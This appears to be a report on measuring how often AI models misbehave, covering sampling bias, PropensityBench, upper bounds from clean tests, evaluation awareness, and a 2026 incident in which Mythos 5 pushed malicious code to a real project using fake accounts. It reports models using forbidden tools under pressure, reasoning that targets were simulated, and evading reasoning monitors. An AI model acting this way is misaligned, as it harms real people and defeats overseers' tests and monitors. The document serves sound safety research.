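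The institute chose its mix of test conditions to produce more misconduct. Of the runs it planned, 75% had a goal conflict, half included a threat to replace the model, and only 15% included an instruction to avoid unwanted or misaligned actions. In an invented example, if a model misbehaves in 20% of runs with a goal conflict and 2% of runs without one, a test with the institute's mix would give a rate of 15.5%. If only 1% of actual tasks involve a goal conflict, the rate in actual use would be about 2.2%. Even that would be too high if the 2% came from a scenario that someone had altered until it produced misconduct.

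GPT-5's results show how much a pooled rate can depend on how often each environment is run. The judge found unsanctioned behavior in 678 of the model's 7,557 runs, or 9%. All 678 came from one environment, in which the model compiles a review and should flag an incorrect automated decision. The team ran this environment far more often than the others because it ran more tests where they would most reduce its uncertainty. Giving all 11 environments equal weight lowers the figure to 2.7%, and leaving this one out lowers it to zero. The researchers note that some failures in this environment could be honest mistakes by models confused about the task.

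Relative effects could still help a developer that had a baseline from another source. If the rate in ordinary tasks were one in a million, an odds ratio of 4 for goal conflict would suggest a rate of about four in a million when there is a conflict. This assumes that the ratio is the same in ordinary tasks as in the altered scenarios, which nobody has shown. The baseline would have to come from tasks not selected for misconduct. A test on such tasks might well find no misconduct, which would give the developer only an upper limit on the rate.

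### A benchmark that applies pressure

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) used many more scenarios and selected for misconduct more openly. Its 979 scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation (an AI system copying itself or gathering resources). Combining each with six kinds of pressure gives 5,874 tasks.

In every task, the model has two tools that could do the job, one safe and one harmful. The instructions name the harmful tool, forbid its use and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, with an explanation that the fault lies in the underlying system rather than in anything the model did. The model can keep trying, give up or use the forbidden tool.

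If the model does not use the forbidden tool, it gets a series of 12 increasingly urgent messages from increasingly senior people. The messages might concern a deadline, financial losses, a shortage of resources, a threat to the model, an offer of more power or a reduction in oversight. The model has up to 12 turns before the first message and up to 12 after each one, for a maximum of 156. The task counts as a failure if the model uses the forbidden tool even once.

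| Model | No pressure | Up to full pressure | Full pressure, harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models said no in more than 99% of scenarios on average, so the failures probably did not come from misunderstanding the rules. That makes the benchmark better evidence of misaligned behavior than a test that a confused model could fail.

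The average of 46.9% describes tasks in which the permitted method is broken, a forbidden shortcut works and someone keeps pushing for results. Agents sometimes face situations like this, but the benchmark doesn't measure how often. Even the no-pressure column comes from tasks in which the permitted method never works. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, so these are not rates for current systems.

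The failure rate also depends on what counts as one trial. A single use of the forbidden tool is a failure, so each added level of pressure gives the model another chance to fail. If the failure rate is 18.6% with no pressure, an additional chance of only 3.5% at each of the 12 levels would raise it to about 47%. Because that figure covers all the levels together, a developer could not apply it to each request that its model receives.

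### A score that ranks models

*PropensityBench* at least reports the share of tasks in which something happened. The loss-of-control score in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* is further from a probability. It combines "misaligned motive" (M) with two other factors, harm-enabling capability (C) and monitoring evasion (E). The researchers divided these into 13 aspects and measured them with 29 tasks. They averaged the aspects within each factor and multiplied the results:

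score = M × C × E

The 13 models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers simulated 400 cases in which a model could, for example, shut down a competing program or persuade another AI to share its access to a database. A case counted as a failure if the model achieved the harmful objective and a monitor, GPT-4.1, did not catch it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84. Across individual models and scenarios it was 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

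Even a correlation of 0.84 does not mean the score is a probability, because dividing every score by 1,000 would leave the correlation unchanged. Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of the simulated cases, nearly twice the highest score any model received.

The factors in the score are not probabilities of misconduct either. A model that asks for clarification when a question is ambiguous gets a higher curiosity score, which raises its score for misaligned motive. The capability factor includes knowledge of hazardous chemistry. Even if the motive and evasion factors were probabilities, multiplying them would assume they were independent. Suppose a model has a misaligned motive in 40% of situations and would evade monitoring in 30%. The product is 12%, but if the model evades monitoring only when it has the motive, the two occur together in 30% of situations. A developer that put the score into a risk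 model would also count capability and evasion twice, because they already affect the probability that an attempt succeeds.

The failure rates in the simulation cannot replace the score because they are not natural rates. In at least one scenario, the system prompt includes an instruction to copy malicious code to a hidden folder before deleting the original. A model that does so is obeying a harmful instruction, which is a different problem from acting against its developer on its own initiative.

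### Separating the model from the test

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, criticize the usual practice of reporting one overall rate because it depends on the mix of situations in the test. They propose estimating a property of the model separately from the properties of the tasks. Psychologists already do this for ability with item response theory, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the person's ability θ and the question's difficulty b:

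P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The slope a controls how sharply the chance rises with ability. More ability always helps. But a model can have too much of a propensity or too little, so the researchers give each task an "ideal band" from l to u:

P(success) = A × σ(k(θ − l)) × σ(k(u − θ))

k controls how steep the edges of the band are, and A makes the probability equal 1 in the middle. One of the researchers' examples offers a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A reckless model would choose the chance of $500, and an overcautious one would take the $10. On the researchers' scale of risk aversion, the ideal band for this question runs from −3 to 1. A model at −1, the middle of the band, always chooses correctly, and a model at either edge chooses correctly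 about half the time. With a basic slope of 1, a model at 3 would choose correctly only about 4% of the time.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 use a written rubric to assign each question a band. They then estimated θ for a model by finding the value that best fitted its right and wrong answers to about 250 questions. When they used system prompts to push 12 models in either direction, the estimates usually moved as intended.

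The estimates also slightly improved predictions of performance on other tasks. The researchers measured this with AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. On six existing benchmarks, adding propensity estimates to capability estimates raised AUROC by an average of 0.019 when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark being tested. There was no clear gain when it had been trained on questions from the same benchmarks.

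This approach could eventually help with the propensity term. A developer could estimate θ once, assign bands to a random sample of its model's actual tasks and calculate the expected rate of failure across them. The mix of situations would then come from actual use and not from the test. So far, however, the researchers have tried the method on a preference for red or blue, risk aversion, extraversion and a tendency to answer questions beyond the model's knowledge, none of which is misaligned behavior.

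Some misaligned behavior might fit an ideal band, because a model can be too deferential or too ready to act alone. In the startup scenario, GPT-5.5 helped the founder hide the payment in some runs, and in another it warned his investors from his laptop after he had told it to stop. But less sabotage is always better, so its band has only one edge, and the formula reduces to the ordinary one for ability.

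For rare sabotage, the estimate would come from the assumed shape of the curve at its far end, where there are no data. With a slope of 1, going from a failure rate of one in 100 to one in a million takes about nine units of θ, but the rubric describes only six, from −3 to 3.

### What a reviewer should ask about a reported rate

A developer that submits a rate should state its sampling frame, meaning the situations the test cases came from and how the evaluators chose them. A reviewer needs to know how many drafts the evaluators discarded, whether they altered scenarios after seeing results, and how they weighted the rest. GPT-5's 9% illustrates why any pooled figure should come with results for each environment. The developer should also account for runs that failed to complete, because losing them would bias the rate if misconduct made a crash more likely. About 6% of the institute's runs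 did not complete, and the team checked the error messages and traced more than 95% of these failures to outside infrastructure.

Errors by the judge need their own estimate. If the true rate is q, the judge catches a fraction s of real misconduct, and it wrongly flags a fraction f of innocent runs, the reported rate will be:

reported rate = sq + f(1 − q)

Suppose a judge catches 95% of misconduct and wrongly flags 1% of the runs that contain none. If the true rate of misconduct is 20%, the reported rate is 19.8%, which is close enough. If the true rate is 0.1%, the reported rate is about 1.1%, and roughly nine in ten flags are false. A judge can therefore work well in a test that elicits misconduct but be too inaccurate to measure ordinary behavior. People can remove the false alarms by checking every flagged run, but they also have to check a sample of the unflagged runs to estimate how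 much the judge missed.

The judge's errors may also be systematic. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. The correct answer was always no. When warned that this answer would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview was wrong in 85.6% of its judgments. When the prompt reversed the consequence, it was wrong in 16.7%. GPT-5.5, the judge for the rates in the case studies, was wrong 11.1% of the time under the original warning. These are not general error rates, because the researchers picked transcripts that touched on values Claude models tend to defend. But they show that a developer should check its judge on transcripts from the same test, using the same prompt.

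With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's wrong labels as a judge fell to 6.7%, but it gave no valid label in 75.6% of cases, mostly because it refused. A developer that left those cases out of its total could make the judge look far more reliable than it was.

Pre-registration, in which researchers publish their questions and planned analysis in advance, makes it harder to choose a flattering result afterward. Järviniemi and colleagues pre-registered their study and listed their departures from the plan, such as leaving out three models that cost too much to run. For a propensity term, the plan should also fix the scenarios, the scoring rule and the number of runs before evaluators test the model version. Pre-registration cannot make a scenario representative if evaluators have already altered it to produce misconduct.

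Finally, the developer should report how much the rate changes when the wording changes but the substance doesn't. Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, ran the same kind of audit on one Qwen model in six languages. A judge scored scheming on a ten-point scale, and the scores averaged 34.2% higher in the four languages that probably made up less of the training data. This is a difference in scores, not rates, and imperfect translation may explain part of it.

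*PropensityBench* reports that o4-mini's failure rate under pressure was 15.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points across three repetitions. The rate rose to 59.3% when Sehwag and colleagues gave the forbidden tools harmless-sounding names without changing what the tools did or the warnings about them. The small variation across repetitions gave no indication that renaming the tools would have such a large effect.

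## Setting an upper limit when tests find few or no failures

Tests on ordinary tasks may find no misconduct. Suppose a developer draws 10,000 tasks at random from its model's actual work, runs them as tests and finds no tampering with safety research. The propensity q could still be above zero, because a model that tampers very rarely will often complete 10,000 tasks without doing so. But the developer can calculate how high q would have to be for finding no tampering to be surprising.

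### The rule of three

If the trials are independent and the model fails each one with probability q, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of q at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When q is small, ln(1 − q) is very close to −q, so:

q ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 10,000 clean tests, the limit is 0.0003 per task.

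*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two meanings of "95% confidence". Here it means that if the true rate were above the limit, the tests would have had at most a 5% chance of finding no failures. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the limit, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

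A stricter confidence level or a few failures changes only the 3. At 99% confidence, it becomes 4.6. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a safety system that handles 4,602 demands without failing, which supports a failure rate below one in 1,000 at that level. At 95% confidence, one failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, and two failures raise it to about 6.3.

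The developer's agents perform 10 million tasks a year in which they could tamper, so a limit of 0.0003 per task allows up to 3,000 attempts a year. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, those attempts would cause 0.3 harmful events a year, or about one every three years. To keep harmful events to 0.01 a year, a reviewer would need a limit of one attempt in 100,000 tasks, which would require about 300,000 independent tests with no tampering attempts.

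### When 10,000 tests are worth 200

Evaluators often run the same scenario many times, and those runs are not independent. If a model has no propensity to tamper in one scenario, repeating that scenario another 99 times adds little information about other scenarios.

Suppose the 10,000 tests were really 100 scenarios run 100 times each. The within-scenario correlation, ρ, measures how far runs of the same scenario share a result. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree. With m runs per scenario and n runs in total, the standard correction from survey sampling is:

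effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 runs are equivalent to 10,000 / 50.5, or about 200, independent trials. The upper limit rises from 0.03% to about 1.5%, so there could be up to 150,000 attempts and 15 harmful events a year. More runs of the same scenarios would barely help, since even a million runs of each would only be equivalent to about 200 independent trials. The developer needs more scenarios, and they can't all be variations on one template.

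It also needs a value for ρ, which cannot be estimated from a clean record because every run has the same result. Tests that do produce failures suggest that ρ can be high. In the UK AI Security Institute's study, all of GPT-5's failures came from a single environment. A cautious reviewer could set ρ to 1 and count each scenario once, which gives a limit of about 3%. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, warn that even small departures from independence can greatly change estimates of software reliability.

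### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers met the same problem when computers began to control aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed to fail in only one in a billion ten-hour flights. Testing one copy would take an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, to produce a single failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years, and testers could rarely afford more than ten copies.

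AI developers have the advantage that they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, often faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month in use, but takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing. A developer might therefore have enough machine time to run 300,000 tests. It is harder to find 300,000 sufficiently different, realistic tasks and to check the results, which Butler and Finelli noted often takes longer than running the program.

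Engineers hoped to avoid the testing problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and using the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two of the three will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli showed that measuring how rarely versions fail together takes as much testing as measuring the whole system's reliability directly. A developer that used three AI models to check one another's work would have the same problem, especially if the models had similar training.

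Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what someone with no prior knowledge should expect after a period t₀ without failure. They found that the chance of getting through a further period t is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A model that has completed a run of tests without a failure has a 50% chance of completing an equally long run without one. After 10,000 clean tests, there would be only a 0.1% chance that the next 10 million tasks contain no attempt at misaligned behavior. A higher estimate would require some other reason to trust the model.

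One such reason could be the developer's track record, which Anthropic's risk reports rely on in part. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight well-behaved models in a row, the chance that the ninth is well-behaved would be 90%. Littlewood and Strigini thought this formula was probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Another problem for AI models is that some of the eight "successes" may be failures that nobody has noticed.

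Retraining also limits what a developer can claim. If one test in 10,000 reveals tampering, the developer will probably retrain the model and run the test again. The other 9,999 results then describe only the model before retraining. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued that a bad bug fix can make a program worse by any amount, and they saw no way to gain confidence in a fix except to run the program for a long time afterward.

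### Starting from a partial prior belief

A developer usually has other evidence, such as a review of the training process. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with test results, but it requires a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible value of q. Nobody could justify a prior in such detail. When tests find few or no failures, the details the developer made up could largely determine the answer.

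Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that the developer can defend, such as "we are 90% confident that q is at most one in 10 million". Infinitely many priors are consistent with this statement. The method gives the result for the prior that is least favorable to the claim the developer wants to make.

Zhao and colleagues derived the formula for self-driving cars. Let θ be the prior confidence that q is at most ε, and let p be the upper limit that the developer wants to establish. When there are no failures, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, where the model violates the limit but is as hard as possible to catch. After n clean tests, the confidence that q is at most p is therefore at least:

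θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

By the classical calculation, a self-driving car must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million such miles, while one who is only 10% confident of this needs 476 million.

For the developer that wants a limit of one in 100,000 per task, the same formula gives:

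| Prior confidence that q is at most 1 in 10 million | Clean tests needed for 95% confidence that q is at most 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 519,000 |
| 50% | 297,000 |
| 90% | 75,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

With 50% prior confidence, the developer needs almost as many tests as under the rule of three, but with 95% the developer needs none, so a reviewer should focus on where the 95% came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing prior confidence on the fraction of similar systems that passed similar checks and later proved to be free of faults, but no comparable record exists for hidden misalignment.

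The method helps more when the risk model uses an average rate. Bishop and colleagues showed that if someone has confidence 1 − x that the failure rate is at most y, the average before any testing could be as high as x + y − xy, because the remaining probability x could all fall on a system that fails every time. With 90% confidence in one in 10 million, the worst-case average is about 10%, or a million attempts a year. But a model that tampered that often would fail a test almost immediately. After 10,000 clean tests, the worst-case average is about four in a million, or 40 attempts a year. A prior that treated every rate as equally likely would give an average of one in 10,000, or 1,000 attempts a year.

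At 40 attempts a year, the expected number of harmful events is 0.004, which is below the reviewer's 0.01 even though the developer ran only 10,000 tests. This does not contradict the table, because an average and a 95% limit are different claims. Salako and Muhammad emphasize that a prior that is conservative for one claim may not be conservative for another. Zhao and colleagues found that using the wrong worst case produces optimistic errors, so a standard would have to state which claim it requires.

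Tests without failures cannot bring the worst-case average failure rate below the bound in the expert's prior. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is at most 0.0005. The worst-case average falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 tests without failures and 0.000504 after 1,000. To get below 0.0005, the expert has to add another belief, such as a 50% chance that the software has no faults, which lowers the figure after 1,000 tests to 0.00019.

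### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

Counting passes and failures wastes some information, because a language model that answers a query safely once may have a small chance of answering it badly the next time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used these small chances to forecast failures that had not yet happened. Their method has five steps:

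1. Draw a sample of queries from the same source as the queries that the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that the model's output shows the behavior. Evaluators can sample many outputs and count or, if the behavior is one specific sentence, calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each word.
3. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
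4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, where S is the share of queries that score above ψ.
5. Extend the line to S = 1/n, which gives the expected score of the riskiest query among n, and convert that score back to a probability.

In a hypothetical example, evaluators test 1,000 queries. One query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and one in 1,000 has at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight-line trend continues, it falls by another third with every tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 10⁻¹·⁸, or 1.7%. A test that sampled one output for each of the original 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found no failures.

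Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, since a forecast of 0.1% would count as correct if the true value were anywhere from 0.01% to 1%. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low.

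In Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Jones and colleagues also tried to forecast misaligned actions. They gave a model 100,000 system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about power-seeking, self-preservation and copying itself elsewhere. One question offers a choice between creating new policies, which counts as power-seeking, and analyzing existing ones. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method. But when no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that multiple-choice answers may not reflect what a model does on more open-ended prompts.

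The 86% is also for the riskiest query, while the propensity term is an average over all tasks. The most comparable result comes from forecasts of the chance that at least one output in a whole deployment is harmful. Those forecasts, made from 1,000 queries, were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 20.

For agents, even the second step may be impractical. When Jones and colleagues had to estimate probabilities by sampling, they used 100 to 500 outputs per query. Repeating a day-long task 500 times is expensive, and if the chance of sabotage is one in 10,000 per run, those runs would probably show none. If every task in the sample scores zero, there is no trend to extrapolate.

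### Later tests of the extrapolation

Extending the line assumes that it stays nearly straight out to the scale of actual use and that the sample includes the kinds of input that will cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states both assumptions and tests the method on real user prompts that a public dataset had marked as toxic, forecasting the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested. In one set, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for another 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

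*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports more encouraging results, but from an easier test. It used 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, and randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 queries to evaluation and the rest to deployment. Nearly every request in the deployment set would therefore have had a paraphrase in the evaluation set, and the deployment set was little more than twice as large as the evaluation set.

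Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its worst failures fall on the line. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments. However, the training used large simulated deployments that contained the rare, risky inputs. They point out that no forecast based only on common inputs can succeed if a model's behavior on those inputs carries little information about its behavior on rare ones.

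Another option is importance sampling, in which evaluators oversample risky inputs and then correct for it. If they test one kind of task 1,000 times as often as it arises in use, they count each failure as a thousandth of a failure. This avoids extrapolation, but the evaluators have to know which tasks are risky and how common they are. An open-ended search for failures doesn't meet that condition because, according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), it can find where a model fails but not how probable the failure is.

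### Triggers missing from the sample

These methods work best for misconduct that is fairly common and arises independently across many kinds of task. They can even rule out a hidden disposition if it would show up in tests. The misaligned model in Case B, which tampers in 1% of tasks, would have about a 5% chance of passing all of 300 independent tests and almost no chance of passing all of 10,000.

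The model that tampers only when a one-in-a-million code word appears would probably show no tampering in 300,000 randomly chosen tests, because there is a 74% chance that none of them would include the word. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 3 million tests to have a 95% chance of including it at least once. Ordinary software has many faults this rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

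The limit of one in 100,000 would still be correct for this model, whose propensity is one in a million. But the model would make ten attempts a year, and the calculation of 0.01 harmful events assumed that only one attempt in 10,000 succeeds. If the code word appeared where safeguards were weak and half the attempts succeeded, there would be five harmful events a year.

The rule of three does not cover triggers that cannot appear in the tests, such as a date after testing ends or convincing evidence that nobody is running a test. A model with such a trigger could pass any number of tests, and the calculated limit would keep falling while the model's propensity in actual use stayed the same.

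## Whether test behavior predicts behavior in use

The propensity term concerns how a model behaves in use. Running 10,000 tests without finding misaligned behavior puts an upper bound on the rate in use only if the model behaves the same way in both settings, and a model that can recognize a test may behave differently during one.

### How many tests count

Let a be the share of tests that the model treats as real use. Suppose it misbehaves at rate q in those tests, as it would at work, and never misbehaves in the tests it recognizes. The chance of a clean record over n independent tests is then (1 − aq)ⁿ, and the rule of three becomes:

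q ≈ 3/(an)

If a model makes no attempts at misaligned behavior in 10,000 tests and treats every test as real, the 95% upper limit on its rate of attempts is 0.03%. If it treats only 5% of the tests as real, only 500 count and the limit rises to 0.6%. Over 10 million tasks a year, that allows up to 60,000 attempts instead of 3,000. If the developer doesn't know what share of the tests the model treats as real and can't rule out zero, the tests set no limit, however many are run.

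If a model recognizes half the tests, the limit only doubles, so a developer doesn't need undetectable tests. It does need a defensible lower limit on a, the share of tests the model takes for real, which is hard to get because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The tests it takes for real may also reveal little about misbehavior. A model is probably most likely to recognize a test that offers an obvious chance to misbehave, so the 500 it takes for real could mostly be dull tasks in which it has nothing to gain by misbehaving.

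Recognizing a test can also make a model misbehave more often, since it may see no harm in attacking targets it thinks are fake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes simulation awareness, in which a model recognizes that its surroundings are simulated, from evaluation awareness, in which it recognizes that someone is testing its alignment. Simulation awareness could make a test overstate the rate of misbehavior in use, while evaluation awareness could make the test understate it.

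### Signs of awareness in 2026 models

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it acknowledged that evaluation awareness limited what the model's alignment results showed. Apollo Research found such awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, according to Forkast. In 89% of runs of a simulated test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra's written reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated.

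Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing that it was being tested, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes a further finding that in some tests the model was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but the same score is weaker evidence of how a model behaves in use when the model is more aware of being tested. If a fell from 50% to 25% between versions, the limit that the same clean record supports would double.

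Estimates of awareness depend on how evaluators measure it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's runs. When the researchers asked it afterward what the test was for, it identified alignment as at least part of the purpose 45% of the time. Newer Claude models scored much higher on both measures. The Mythos 5 figures would put a at 98% or 55%, and the limit from 10,000 clean tests at 0.031% or 0.055%. Neither value of a is safe to use, because a model can leave a suspicion out of its reasoning, and asking can make it suspect something it hadn't before.

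A more direct method is to change the evidence the model sees and check whether its behavior changes. AISI and Anthropic both did this after Mythos 5 attacked real targets.

### The July 2026 incident

In late July 2026, UK AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge in which models had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* describes such test conditions as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off. AISI had not told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

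In 10 of 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried* attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Mythos 5. These came from nine of that model's 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the attack caused no real-world harm.

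In its reasoning, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas". The simplest explanation is that it thought everything was simulated. If so, the attack was an honest mistake about the facts and would not count toward the propensity term. In July, Anthropic had similarly explained its models' break-ins during cybersecurity tests, but by September it had withdrawn that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

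### Replaying the attack with different evidence

If a false belief caused the attack, evidence against it should have stopped the attack. AISI's researchers tested this by replaying the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions. They ran 25 replays at each of nine levels of evidence. They also asked the model directly about the same situation.

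Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with all 16 edits, so by the rule of three, its chance of stopping was at most about 12%. Yet after only about four edits, it usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model attacked in 3 of 25 replays. At least in this situation, its conduct depended very little on evidence that the target was real and much more on whether the summary prohibited the attack.

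The model also seems to have started from the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real. One was that a project set up for AI coding tools must have an AI maintainer, although many human developers use such tools. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

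Anthropic found a similar result in a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 had uploaded malicious software to a public repository during one of the company's own tests. Anthropic reran the model from chosen points in that test with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the surroundings were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change its behavior unless the evidence was unambiguous, in which case it stopped. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, they were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than the model had been during the task.

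The main weakness of these replays is that they were simulated too. A model that noticed this would have had good reason to ignore the edits, which is why AISI left GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay analysis. This explanation is less convincing for Mythos 5, which said when asked directly that a real person would be harmed. But a model's answer may not reflect what it relied on while working, so the replays are stronger evidence against the simple explanation than for any particular motive.

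The explanation also differs between models. In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. Clues that nobody had authorized the attack made the model significantly less likely to proceed. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but continued in most of Anthropic's reruns.

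A developer therefore can't exclude a failure from its count just because the model's reasoning described the target as simulated. Such descriptions also appear during ordinary work. Järviniemi and colleagues cite a simulation-awareness rate of 0.76% in OpenAI's internal deployment traffic. At that rate, 10 million tasks a year would include 76,000 in which the model described real work as possibly simulated. If it acted recklessly in 1% of those, it would do so 760 times a year.

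The same reasoning can make an attempt harder to catch. Anthropic found that its monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught this kind of behavior. But its newer monitors, which review written reasoning afterward, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify its environment as simulated. A risk estimate that treats the number of attempts and the chance of detection as independent would be too low for a model that reasons this way.

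### Whether newer models are better or more aware

AISI next built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own tests of whether models exceed the scope of such tasks.

| Model | AISI's test | Developer's own test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | about 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | about 30% |
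| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | about 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 0% |

The tests count different things, so their rates need not match. Anthropic counted severely harmful actions in a replica of a misconfigured challenge, while OpenAI counted any case where the model went beyond its authorized target. Even so, the rate for Mythos 5.1 differs by a factor of about 100 across tests, and Astra looks much safer than Sol in OpenAI's test but much more dangerous in AISI's. A developer that could choose its test after seeing these results could largely determine its propensity term.

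Both Claude comparisons show an improvement after Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause. Anthropic suspects better training, because biased reasoning has declined across its released models and more alignment training reduced it on a test the company had kept out of training. AISI can't confidently separate the effect of better alignment from that of the newer models' greater awareness of being tested.

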